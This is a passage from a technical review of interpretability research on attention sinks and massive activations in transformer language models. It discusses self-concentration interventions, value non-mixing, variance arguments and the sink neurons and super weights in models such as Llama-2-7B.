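The average for position 1 also includes its own weight of 1, the 14 tokens at positions 2 to 15, which still give it the full 90%, and the token at position 16, which now gives it nothing:

$$\bar{\alpha}_{1} = \frac{1 + 14 \times 0.9 + 0 + 48 \times 0.45}{64} = 0.55$$

Position 1 passes the 0.5 threshold and position 16 fails, even though every later token gives both the same weight. With an equal split, position 16 could pass only in heads that give the two sinks nearly all of their attention. The near-zero scores in the table are therefore compatible with a new sink as strong as the old one, but they rule out the new sink replacing the old one in many heads.

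### Only the first few layers matter

Kiya and colleagues then forced self-concentration in only some of the layers: the three earliest, three around the middle of the model, the three before the last layer, or the first layer alone. These are the scores at position 16, with the threshold back at 0.3:

| Model | Untouched | All layers | Earliest three | Middle three | Late three | First layer only |
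| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.007 | 0.840 | 0.772 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.001 | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.000 | 0.509 | 0.474 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.430 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.444 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.037 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.139 |

Changing only the first three layers gives 90% to 93% of the score from changing all layers. Changing the middle or late layers adds nothing. The late-layer test could not have raised the score much anyway, because the score counts heads throughout the model. In the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, a change that begins three layers before the last can affect heads in only three layers, which limits the possible increase to about 0.09. The middle-layer test does not have this problem, since nearly half of the model comes after those layers.

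From the fourth layer onwards, the token at position 16 could attend to all earlier tokens, including the first, and it remained a sink. So self-concentration starts the process but doesn't have to continue for the sink to persist. This is expected because a massive activation stays in the residual stream whatever the token attends to afterwards.

The number of early layers needed varies by model. Forcing a token to attend only to itself in the first layer alone has nearly the full effect in Pythia-1B and Mistral-7B, a modest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, and almost none in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B.

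### How Llama-2's first layer separates a lone token from the rest

The result for Llama-2-7B is surprising because other researchers had concluded that its first attention layer identifies the first token. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated why models fail when asked to repeat a word many times. They found that a flat boundary can separate the hidden states of first tokens from those of later tokens after the first attention layer. One neuron in the next feed-forward block, number 912, separates them perfectly.

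Their explanation starts from the queries and keys in this layer. The query and the key that a head computes from the same token are nearly at right angles, so the token's score with itself is close to zero. Other tokens score higher, and Yona and colleagues call the heads "other token detectors" for this reason. Suppose that a token at position 16 scores 0 with itself and 3 with each of the fifteen tokens before it. Its weight on itself is then

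$$\alpha_{16,16} = \frac{e^0}{e^0 + 15\,e^3} \approx 0.003$$

If attention were even, the token's weight on itself would be 0.06. The token's attention output contains almost none of its own value vector, while the first token's output consists entirely of its own. The heads thus widen the difference that the causal mask creates. This doesn't require any information about position, and the same would happen with any token that can attend only to itself.

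Yona and colleagues also found that different heads do this for different groups of tokens. Head 30's group includes "elements" and "description", and head 4's includes word fragments such as "Sch" and "Com". When they fed the model two tokens from the same group without a BOS token, both tokens had much larger hidden states after layer 1 than ordinary tokens do, with lengths of 18.4 and 16.5 for "Sch Com" and 19.0 and 14.3 for "elements description". The second token could attend to the first, but the head responsible for their group seems to have acted on the pair much as it does on a lone token. These are only two examples, and it is unknown how often such pairs have this effect.

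If the first layer were enough to mark a token as first, forcing self-concentration there should have created a sink in Llama-2-7B. Instead, the score at position 16 rose only from 0.007 to 0.024. The two findings can both be right. Yona and colleagues showed that hidden states after the first layer contain enough information to tell a first token from a later one, but not that this information survives if the token begins to take in other tokens' values in the next layer. In Llama-2-7B, the massive activation appears in the feed-forward block of layer 1, after two rounds of attention. A token that Kiya and colleagues isolated only in layer 0 attended normally in layer 1, and the values it gathered there may have obscured the information that marked it as first.

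On this reading, layer 1 must contribute, and the third early layer cannot help create the massive activation because it already exists by then. Running the intervention on layer 1 alone, and on layers 0 and 1 together, would show whether both are necessary. An unsigned note from April 2026 describes a similar experiment on Qwen3-8B, in which preventing a token from attending to earlier tokens in the first two layers made it a sink about as strong as the first token. The note is informal and reports only averages, so it adds little to the other evidence.

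Yona and colleagues found similar later stages in Llama-1, Llama-3 and Mistral, but they describe the first attention layer's behavior as unique to Llama-2.

### Undoing the first token's isolation

These interventions show that self-concentration in the early layers is sufficient for a sink in four trained models, given weights that respond to it. Training doesn't always produce such weights, as the small models that lost their sink without a BOS token show. The interventions don't show that self-concentration is necessary, and two earlier cases, the BOS token at position 16 and the moved position vector in GPT-2, had sinks without it.

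An ordinary first token could still depend on attending only to itself to become a sink, which can be tested by letting it attend to other tokens. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, did this to turn the first token into a summary of the prompt. At one layer, while the model reads the prompt, they let the first token attend to all the tokens after it. Later layers then gave it less attention in every setting they tried, though the drop ranged from 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B to 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text.

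The difference could have several causes. Llama-3.1-8B has a real BOS token, whose starting vector may be enough to support a sink on its own. Qwen models normally have none, so what Zhu and colleagues call BOS there is presumably just the first token of the prompt. A sink at that token may depend more on having nothing before it. The choice of layer should matter too. Once the massive activation has formed, a blend of ordinary values can hardly change the direction of the hidden state, but the same blend in an earlier layer might prevent the activation from forming. Zhu and colleagues selected layers by their effect on accuracy, separately for each model and task. Their experiment therefore shows that the first token's isolation helps support the sink, but not how much the sink depends on that isolation in the early layers, where it should matter most.

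### Sinks at full stops and line breaks

Some models also form sinks at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks, even though these have many earlier tokens to attend to. Sun and colleagues argue that delimiters, like the first token, attend mostly to themselves in the early layers. The reason is that RMSNorm multiplies each entry of the normalised vector by a learned scale factor. The starting vectors of delimiters point in almost the same direction as the vector of scale factors, so they come out longer than other tokens' vectors.

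A longer vector produces both a longer query and a longer key. If a delimiter's normalised vector is twice as long as usual, its scores with other tokens double, but its score with itself quadruples. If that score is positive, the softmax can then put most of the weight on the delimiter itself, regardless of the tokens before it. Self-concentration would then arise naturally, but in many heads rather than all of them.

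If this is right, mid-sequence sinks support the self-concentration account more than they count against it. But the argument doesn't explain why only the first full stop or line break has massive activations in Llama-2-7B. Every full stop has the same starting vector, so every one should attend to itself in the same way in the first layer. Delimiters would also have to be exceptions to the pattern Yona and colleagues found in that layer, where tokens attend to other tokens and not to themselves.

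The restriction to the first delimiter may not be unique to Llama-2. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) runs the sentences "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through models that replace some or all of their softmax attention layers with more efficient linear attention. The massive activations concentrate on "Summer" and the first full stop. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether their account covers sinks that arise naturally in the middle of a text, and nobody seems to have tested this by preventing a delimiter from attending to itself.

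### Models without a causal mask

Sinks also appear in models where every token can attend to every other. These models are harder to reconcile with a general claim about self-concentration, because no token in them is forced to attend only to itself. Kiya and colleagues point to two older findings. Kobayashi and colleagues showed in 2020 that many heads in BERT, an early language model that reads text in both directions, give large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. Bondarenko and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2023 for uninformative background patches in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token.

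Diffusion language models are a closer comparison, because they generate text and can be as large as the Llama models in the intervention tests. They start from placeholders called mask tokens (unrelated to the causal mask) and fill them in over many steps. Attention runs in both directions. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares three of these models. Sinks appear at the beginning, in the middle and towards the end of the text, and many of them move. A sink may stay at one position for several steps and then vanish.

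Sink locations depend more on what the tokens are in LLaDA-8B and more on their positions in Dream-7B, while MMaDA-8B has static sinks that look more like those of ordinary language models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that sinks in diffusion language models often fall on mask tokens and white space, which carry little meaning. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hiding the strongest sinks during generation does little damage, which suggests that these models depend less on any particular sink than ordinary language models do.

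Transformers can therefore form sinks without self-concentration. The causal mask may instead determine where the sink forms. It forces the first token to attend only to itself, and in most of the RoPE models tested the sink forms there. In LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model without the mask, no position is restricted this way, and the sink changes position. This comparison is only suggestive, because diffusion models also differ from ordinary language models in their training task and in how they generate text. Training two models that differ only in the causal mask would be a cleaner test.

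## Why would an unmixed value vector matter?

The rest of the model receives only a token's attention output, not the attention weights that produced it. Producing the same output in another way should therefore have the same effect as self-concentration. Building on this point, Kiya and colleagues propose that self-concentration leads to massive activations and sinks because it keeps a token's value vector from mixing with others, a state they call value non-mixing.

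Position $i$ is in this state if every value vector it gives any weight to equals its own:

$$\{\, v_j \mid j \le i,\ \alpha_{i,j} > 0 \,\} = \{ v_i \}$$

The weights sum to one, and an average of identical vectors is that same vector, so

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j W_O = v_i W_O$$

The definition is strict. Softmax gives every visible token some weight, however small, so without an intervention a token is unmixed only if all the tokens before it have the same value vector. In practice, that means the token at position 1 or a run of identical tokens at the start of the text. A token that puts 99.9% of its weight on itself doesn't qualify. (Mixing has a different sense here from the over-mixing that Barbero and colleagues describe.)

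### Repeating a single token

A sequence that repeats one token can separate self-concentration from value non-mixing, which ordinary text can't do because its first token always has both. In "home home home home", all four tokens start with the same vector, so they have the same value vector in layer 0. Their attention outputs are therefore equal however they distribute their weights. They enter layer 1 with equal hidden states, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. RoPE doesn't change this because it doesn't modify values. In a longer sequence, the token at position 40 can spread its attention over 40 tokens, but its output is still a single value vector.

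A different token breaks the pattern from the point where it appears. In "home home cat home", the first two tokens are unmixed, and everything from "cat" onwards blends two kinds of value vector. Kiya and colleagues compared four conditions: all tokens identical, or one different token at position 1, 2 or 3. For each condition and model, they ran 100 sequences of 64 tokens, choosing the tokens at random and leaving out the BOS token. These are the sink scores of position 1 at threshold 0.3:

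| Model | All identical | Different token at 1 | Different token at 2 | Different token at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.000 | 0.775 | 0.796 | 0.683 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.000 | 0.774 | 0.804 | 0.688 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.000 | 0.548 | 0.540 | 0.418 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.000 | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The sequences of identical tokens have no sink because a sink has to draw more attention than the other tokens, and here all 64 tokens would draw attention equally if not for their rotations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first token still has massive activations, but so does every other position.

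So a token can develop massive activations without attending only to itself. This follows from the equations, because if the first token has massive activations and all the others have the same hidden state, they must have them too. Since the result follows from the equations, we can't tell from it which property of an unmixed value vector matters. It might be that nothing else is blended in, or that the vector is unusually large or points in an unusual direction.

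The other three conditions are also a weaker test of the hypothesis than their scores suggest. Position 1 attends only to itself in all of them, so a sink there fits either explanation. The second "home" in "home home cat home" is more informative because it is unmixed but can split its attention between two positions. In Llama-3.2-3B, it has massive activations and attracts attention, as the hypothesis predicts.

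The scores at a stricter threshold suggest that the same happens in two other models. With the different token at position 2, position 1 scores 0.65 in Llama-2-7B, 0.67 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.38 in Qwen2-7B at threshold 0.5. With the different token at position 3, the scores drop to 0.08, 0.02 and 0.02. This is what we should see if positions 1 and 2 now share the sink. Suppose that a head gives the pair 90% of its attention, split equally, and that position 2 also splits its own attention equally. The average for position 1 is then

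$$\bar{\alpha}_1 = \frac{1 + 0.5 + 62 \times 0.45}{64} \approx 0.46$$

which passes a threshold of 0.4 but not 0.5.

### The weak results in Mistral and Pythia

Mistral-7B's low scores are not very surprising, since its first position hardly works as a sink on ordinary text either when the BOS token is missing. Pythia-1B's result is harder to explain, because its first position scores 0.73 on WikiText without a BOS token but almost zero here.

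Sequence length explains part of this. Kiya and colleagues repeated the experiment with sequences of 16 to 256 tokens. These are the scores at threshold 0.3 with the different token at position 1:

| Model | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens | 256 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
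| Qwen2-7B | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At 16 tokens, Pythia scores 0.62 with the different token, compared with 0.007 when all the tokens are identical. The different token clearly has an effect, but the effect disappears in longer sequences.

A mild preference for the first token would produce this pattern. Suppose a head gives the first token three times as much weight as each of the others. In a sequence of 16 tokens, the first token's average weight is 0.37, which passes the threshold. With 64 tokens, the same preference gives an average of only 0.15, because many more tokens share the attention. In a strong sink, the first token gets more weight than all the others combined, so the length of the sequence matters much less.

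It is unclear why the preference is mild in these sequences and strong in natural text. Pythia's later repeats may return to a nearly unmixed state after only a few tokens and then compete with the first token. This would fit what Kiya and colleagues saw in sequences of seven tokens, where the inserted token and the one after it received visibly less attention than the other repeats. They suggest that the similarity between the two tokens' value vectors may matter, and leave this to future work. They also report that the effect depends on the choice of tokens in Mistral and Pythia but appears consistently in the other three models. So far, the experiment supports the hypothesis well in those three models, weakly in Mistral, and hardly at all in Pythia.

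### Averaging reduces variance

Li and colleagues describe the first token's peculiarity in statistical terms. Consider one entry of the value vectors, and suppose that it varies from token to token with variance $\sigma^2$. If the tokens' values are independent, their weighted average has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{i,j} v_j\Big) = \sigma^2 \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{i,j}^2$$

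Attention thus multiplies the variance by the sum of the squared weights. Here are some examples:

| Case | Sum of squared weights | Share of variance left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First token | 1² | 1 |
| Even attention over 16 different tokens | 16 × (1/16)² | 0.06 |
| Half the weight on one of 16 different tokens, the rest spread evenly | (1/2)² + 15 × (1/30)² | 0.27 |
| Even attention over 16 identical tokens | 16 × (1/16)² | 1 |

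The formula doesn't apply to the last case, because identical values are not independent. Their average varies as much as any one of them. Li and colleagues use this to explain why repeated tokens can behave like a first token.

Real text falls between these extremes, because words recur and related tokens have similar value vectors. If every pair of values has the correlation $\rho$, the share of variance left is

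$$\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{i,j}^2$$

If the value vectors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, uniform attention over 16 tokens leaves 0.53 of the variance, compared with 0.06 if they are uncorrelated. The first token's advantage therefore depends on both how varied the text is and how widely later tokens spread their attention.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, derived the same decline while studying how a model without positional encodings can tell where a token is. In an untrained model the attention scores are all close to zero, so attention is nearly even and the variance at position $i$ is proportional to $1/i$. When they fed random vectors to such a model and trained a small classifier on its outputs, the classifier could estimate each token's position, and its estimates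 improved as they added layers. In a model without the causal mask, every token averages over the whole sequence, so the variance is the same everywhere and carries no information about position.

This helps explain how Gu and colleagues' model without positional encodings could form a sink at position 1. It also shows why that position stands out more than any other. When attention is spread evenly, the variance halves from position 1 to position 2, but falls by less than 2% from position 63 to position 64.

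Variance may not be the only clue to position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes positional information to similarities between nearby embeddings. Averaging would also produce such similarities, since positions 15 and 16, for example, average over almost the same tokens.

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) checked the derivation on an untrained attention block with 32 random vectors. (Siquan Li is also the first author of the paper on variance in trained models.) The standard deviation of the outputs followed the predicted curve, $1/\sqrt{i}$, almost exactly. They conclude that the first token is peculiar before any training. But the derivation holds because attention is nearly even at that stage, so the model has no sink yet, and training still has to turn the difference in variance into a sink.

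Training also changes the attention pattern, so the decline might not survive. Chi and colleagues trained a model without positional encodings and found the same decline in layer 0, but not in the higher layers. Li and colleagues used random tokens to measure layer 1 of Llama-2-7B, where the massive activation forms. The standard deviation was much higher at position 1 than anywhere else.

They used random tokens because a BOS token has the same value vector in every text, so its variance at position 1 is zero. Yet the BOS token is one of the strongest sinks, which is a problem for the variance account. Variance is also a property of many texts, while a model processes one text at a time, so whatever triggers a massive activation must be a property of the individual vector. The obvious candidate is the vector's distance from the average value vector. Blending pulls an output towards that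 average, so an unmixed output usually lies further away. A BOS token's value vector can also lie far away, even though it never changes.

### Amplifying a token's deviation from the mean

Li and colleagues tested this more directly. They computed the average value vector $\mu$ in each layer from random tokens. Then they took the blended output $o$ of the token at position 11 and enlarged its deviation from the average by a factor $\lambda$:

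$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

As they increased $\lambda$ in Llama-2-7B, the token became a dominant sink. When they multiplied the whole output by the same factor instead, no sink formed. They conclude that the size of the variance is the critical factor and that a longer vector alone is not enough.

A two-dimensional example illustrates the two interventions. Suppose the average value vector is (4, 0) and one token's value vector is (4, 4), so it deviates from the average by (0, 4). Even attention over 16 tokens typically shrinks the deviation to a quarter of its length, giving an output of, say, (4, 1).

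| Output | Vector | Deviation from average direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmixed | (4, 4) | 45° |
| Blended | (4, 1) | 14° |
| Blended, deviation amplified by 4 | (4, 4) | 45° |
| Blended, whole vector scaled by 4 | (16, 4) | 14° |

Amplifying the deviation restores the direction of an unmixed output. Scaling the whole vector makes it longer but leaves its direction unchanged. The RMSNorm before the feed-forward block removes differences in length, so direction is most of what the block has to go on. (The attention output first joins the residual stream, so scaling it does affect the direction of the sum, but only by pulling it towards a blended output.)

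The example also shows that Li and colleagues' conclusion can't be quite right. Multiplying a quantity by $\lambda$ multiplies its variance by $\lambda^2$, whatever its mean. Both interventions therefore give the output the same variance across texts, but only one creates a sink. The experiment is better evidence that the sink depends on the output's deviation relative to the average, that is, on how far the output turns away from the direction that blended outputs share.

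The result also poses a problem for the strict definition of value non-mixing, because the amplified output is still a blend of the values of up to 11 tokens. If that output can create a sink, being unmixed can't be necessary, though it may be the usual reason a token's output ends up far from the average.

It is less clear how large the deviation has to be. Under even attention, amplifying by a factor of about 3.3, the square root of 11, would give position 11 the typical deviation of an unmixed token. Li and colleagues repeated the amplification in Llama-3-8B with a factor of 30, about nine times larger. A sink formed, but they report no scaling control for this model. The experiment shows that a very large deviation is enough in Llama-3-8B, but not whether one of natural size would also be enough.

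### Long repetitions after other text

Kiya and colleagues used sequences of identical tokens with nothing before them. Yona and colleagues studied long repetitions that follow other text, such as "Here is a word:" followed by "poem" many times. They proved that, as the number of repeats grows, the hidden state of the last "poem" approaches the one it would have if it were the only token in the sequence. The theorem holds for any positional encoding that acts only on queries and keys and stays bounded, which includes RoPE.

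The idea behind the proof is that the earlier text gets an ever smaller share of the attention. Let there be $p$ tokens of other text, followed by $n$ repeats of a token with the value vector $v$. Since the weights sum to one, the last token's blended value differs from $v$ only through the weight on the other text:

$$\sum_{j} \alpha_j v_j - v = \sum_{j \le p} \alpha_j (v_j - v)$$

Attention scores in a given model can differ only by so much, so no single weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$ for some constant $\delta$. If no value vector is longer than $r$, each difference $v_j - v$ has a length of at most $2r$. The whole error is then at most

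$$\frac{2rp\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

and shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

For deeper layers, Yona and colleagues argue by induction that if the last token is close to its lone state after one layer, it will also be close after the next. As written, this step doesn't account for the last token's attention to the early repeats, whose hidden states may still be far from the limit. The conclusion still holds because the early repeats' share of the attention also shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows, though convergence may be slower than in a single layer.

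The theorem doesn't determine how many repeats a real model needs. Yona and colleagues found that a sink appeared after about 450 repeats in Llama-1-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B (the last two were versions trained to follow instructions). These numbers fit the results of Kiya and colleagues, who saw no return of massive activations in Llama-2-7B in sequences of 128 tokens with a single different token.

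Such high numbers may seem odd, since under even attention a different token at the start would have less than 2% of the weight after 63 repeats. But Llama-2's first attention layer favours other tokens. If a different token again scores 3 and an identical one 0, the different token's weight is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + n}$$

which is 24% after 63 repeats and still 2% after 1,000. A few such tokens in front of the repetition would have several times as much. What matters is how much weight falls on other tokens, and the number of repeats is only a rough guide to it.

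In Llama-2-7B, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" does not produce a sink, and Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that other factors are involved. These results can't contradict the theorem, because it only describes the limit as the number of repeats grows. Either these tokens don't develop massive activations even on their own, or they need more repeats than the experiment used. The second seems more likely, because nearly every token in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary develops massive activations in first position. Running each of the three words through the model alone would show which explanation is right.

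For tokens that do respond, the change is gradual. In Llama-2-7B, the length of the hidden state after layer 1 grows with the number of repeats until it is similar to the BOS token's. By the strict definition, all of these tokens are mixed, whether other text accounts for 24% of a token's attention or 2%, so the definition doesn't capture how much a token is mixed, which seems to matter.

### An unmixed value or an unusual one?

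Kiya and colleagues emphasise that no other token's value is mixed into the first token's output, while Li and colleagues emphasise that the output is a statistical outlier. Both descriptions are true of the first token in ordinary text. The table compares them on the other cases, using Li and colleagues' sense of variance.

| Case | Strictly unmixed? | High variance? | Far from the average direction? | Outcome |
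| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tokens identical | Yes | Yes | Usually | Massive activations at every position in Llama-3.2-3B |
| Long repetition after other text | No, but nearly | Yes | Usually | Sink, after enough repeats |
| Blend with amplified deviation | No | Yes | Yes | Sink |
| Blend scaled as a whole | No | Yes | No | No sink |

Distance from the average direction fits all four outcomes, while the other two descriptions each fail to fit at least one. But the evidence for it is thin, because the two cases that distinguish it from the others come from one experiment, and only Llama-2-7B had the scaling control.

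A token's output could also be a single value vector from another token. If the token at position 16 attended only to the token at position 15, the sum of the squared weights would be 1, so averaging would not reduce the variance and the output would lie as far from the average as any single value vector. But position 16 would not be in the non-mixing state as Kiya and colleagues define it, because the value vector would not be its own. If position 16 still became a sink, this would favour an explanation based on unusual outputs. If it didn't, the match between a token's value vector and its own hidden state would have to matter, since the feed-forward block's input is the sum of the two. Neither group ran this test, although it requires only a small change to the intervention that Kiya and colleagues used.

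A nearly unmixed value vector may also occur naturally at position 2 in Llama-2-7B. With the scores assumed above, the token there gives 95% of its weight in layer 0 to the token at position 1, and the sum of its squared weights is 0.91. Its output should be almost as variable as the first token's, yet tokens in Llama-2-7B rarely develop massive activations outside the first position. This hints that high variance is not enough on its own to produce them, but the scores are invented, and what happens in layer 1 also matters.

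Progress on these questions probably requires a graded measure of mixing. Kiya and colleagues call for a "Value Mixing Index" that would predict both the sink score and the size of the massive activations, across models and on natural text. The sum of squared weights is easy to compute but ignores the values themselves, so it would treat 16 identical tokens as thoroughly mixed. A simple alternative would be the distance between a token's blended value and its own:

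$$\frac{\big\lVert \sum_{j} \alpha_{i,j} v_j - v_i \big\rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

This is zero for an unmixed token and shrinks steadily over a long repetition. But like the strict definition, it assumes that a token's own value is what matters. It would also have to be combined across heads, and Kiya and colleagues have not identified which heads in the early layers carry the effect.

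## How does a small early difference become a massive activation?

When attention is spread evenly over 16 different tokens, an unmixed output is only about four times as large as a blended one. The largest massive activation in Llama-2-7B, however, is about 13,000 times the median entry. Something must amplify the early difference, and in this model the amplification happens by the end of layer 1.

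### Through the output projection

The output projection $W_O$ could weaken whatever is unusual about an attention output before it reaches the residual stream. Li and colleagues checked this in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B. They ranked the entries of the first token's output by how much they vary across texts, and again by the size of their weights in $W_O$. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.32, so in about 66% of pairs of entries, the one that varies more also has the larger weight. After the projection, the first token's standard deviation was still much higher than that of later tokens.

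The first token's peculiarity would probably survive without any such correlation, although Li and colleagues conclude that the projection preserves it. If averaging shrinks the variation of every entry by the same factor, any linear projection of the result shrinks by that factor too. The correlation matters more when the attention output is added to the residual stream. It makes the output vary more relative to the stream, so an unmixed output has more influence on the direction of the sum.

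### Neuron 7890

The sum passes through RMSNorm into the feed-forward block of layer 1, which has 11,008 neurons. Write $x$ for the normalised hidden state, and $g_n$ and $u_n$ for the weights of neuron $n$ in $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$. The neuron's activation is

$$a_n = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_n^{\top}x)\,(u_n^{\top}x)$$

The block multiplies this number by the neuron's column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ and adds the result to the residual stream. A neuron can therefore add very large values if its weights are large and $x$ points in roughly the same direction as both $g_n$ and $u_n$.

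Li and colleagues found that a few neurons in this block, including neuron 7890, have exceptionally long weight vectors. At position 1, the hidden state aligns well with $g_{7890}$, and its product with $u_{7890}$ is very large. At later positions, the alignment is low or the product is negligible. Most of the neuron's output weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one for entry 2533 of the hidden state, one of the two entries where Llama-2-7B has massive activations. Such a neuron is called a sink neuron (Li and colleagues say "super neuron").

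Research on model compression had already identified the weight that connects neuron 7890 to entry 2533 as Llama-2-7B's "super weight". *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) gives its coordinates as (2533, 7890), and *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) explains that the first coordinate is the entry written to and the second is the neuron that writes to it. In the first paper, restoring this weight after compressing the matrix that contains it was necessary but not sufficient to recover the massive activations.

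Three groups found neuron 7890 by different methods. Li and colleagues looked for long weight vectors, while Yona and colleagues looked for neurons that add the most to the BOS token's hidden state. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, ranked neurons by their activation $a_n$, and neuron 7890 came first in Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues cite Yona's paper, but their method doesn't depend on it.

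### Switching off the sink neurons

To test whether these neurons cause the massive activations, Yona and colleagues set the activations of their top candidates to zero. They kept the neurons whose zeroing greatly reduced the norm of repeated tokens' hidden states.

| Model | Layer | Sink neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-1-7B | 2 | 7003 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 198, 2427 |
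| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

In all four models, switching off the sink neurons greatly reduced the norms of the hidden states of both the BOS token and the repeated tokens. Some reduction was almost certain because of how Yona and colleagues selected the neurons, but it is informative that one or two neurons are enough, out of more than 11,000 in the layer. The same neurons amplify both kinds of token, which also fits the theorem about long repetitions.

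Yona and colleagues also tried a milder intervention to stop repeated tokens from becoming sinks. They copied neuron 7890's up-projection value from position 2, where the neuron is normally inactive, to every later position. The first token kept its massive activation. Llama-2-7B's scores on five standard benchmarks changed by −0.18 to +0.97 percentage points, and the largest drop among the three models they tested was 1.83 points.

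This patch should also weaken the massive activations that Llama-2-7B normally has at the first full stop or line break. The stable scores therefore suggest that the model's performance hardly depends on that second sink, but they don't show whether it depends on the sink at the first token.

### Massive weights

Oh and colleagues directly tested what amplifies the first token's activations in larger models. They gave Llama-3-8B a BOS token and followed it through the early layers. Extreme values appeared first among the neuron activations $a_n$ of one feed-forward block, before any reached the residual stream.

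They define the top-*k* massive weights as the vectors $g_n$ and $u_n$ of the *k* neurons with the largest activations for a BOS token. In Llama-3-8B, where each vector has 4,096 entries, the top five neurons have

$$2 \times 5 \times 4096 = 40{,}960$$

such weights, about 0.0005% of the model. In one test, Oh and colleagues set these weights to zero. In another, they kept them and set all the other weights in the same two matrices to zero, which removes thousands of times as many. The table gives the average perplexity on three text collections and the average accuracy on five tasks.

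| Model | Layer | Measure | Unchanged | Top 5 zeroed | Only top 5 kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | Perplexity | 8.2 | 122.7 | 21.0 |
| | | Accuracy | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3 | Perplexity | 5.4 | 7,707 | 6.9 |
| | | Accuracy | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 5 | Perplexity | 3.6 | 1,135 | 5.8 |
| | | Accuracy | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

Removing five neurons does far more damage than removing all the others in the block. In Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single neuron brings accuracy close to its original level.

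Oh and colleagues' results suggest that, in these models, the most important thing this feed-forward block does is write the massive activation. Their broader inference that pretraining focuses mainly on the massive weights goes too far, because they changed only one of 32, 80 or 126 feed-forward blocks and left the rest of the model intact.

Models depend on these weights to different degrees. Each layer of Mixtral-8x7B has eight feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses two of them for each token. In layer 1, the router gives one expert almost all of the probability for a BOS token. Zeroing the top 50 neurons of that expert makes the model considerably worse but doesn't break it. Gemma-2 hardly changes even when the two matrices are entirely zero. Its blocks normalise their outputs before adding them to the residual stream, and Oh and colleagues found no attention sinks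 in it.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the dependence. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for 579 steps while randomly switching off the massive weights, at first 80% of the time and then less and less often. When they then zeroed the top three neurons, the model fine-tuned this way with DoRA had an accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary DoRA fine-tuning. With LoRA, a simpler method, accuracy rose only from 40.4% to 47.7%. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the DoRA model came to work without the massive activation or other neurons took over producing it.

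### Why the output grows with the square of the alignment

The amplification comes partly from large weights and partly from the block's gated design, which multiplies two functions of the same input. In 2026, Sun and colleagues derived how this design affects a token with massive activations.

They first examined the gate in Llama-2-7B on 1,024 sentences. For the tokens with massive activations, SiLU left both the direction and the length of its input almost unchanged. It can therefore be dropped from the formula. If $D_{k,n}$ is the weight from neuron $n$ to entry $k$ of the hidden state, the block's output in that entry is

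$$F(x)_k \approx \sum_n D_{k,n}\,(g_n^{\top}x)(u_n^{\top}x) = x^{\top}U_k\,x, \qquad U_k = \sum_n D_{k,n}\, g_n u_n^{\top}$$

This is a quadratic form: every term multiplies two entries of $x$. Its value doesn't change if we replace $U_k$ with the symmetric matrix

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(U_k + U_k^{\top})$$

A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or flips a vector. The amount of stretching is the eigenvalue. For the entries with massive activations, Sun and colleagues found that one eigenvalue, $\lambda_k$, is far larger than all the others. Only the input's component along the matching eigenvector $s$, which has length 1, then makes much difference:

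$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^{\top}x)^2$$

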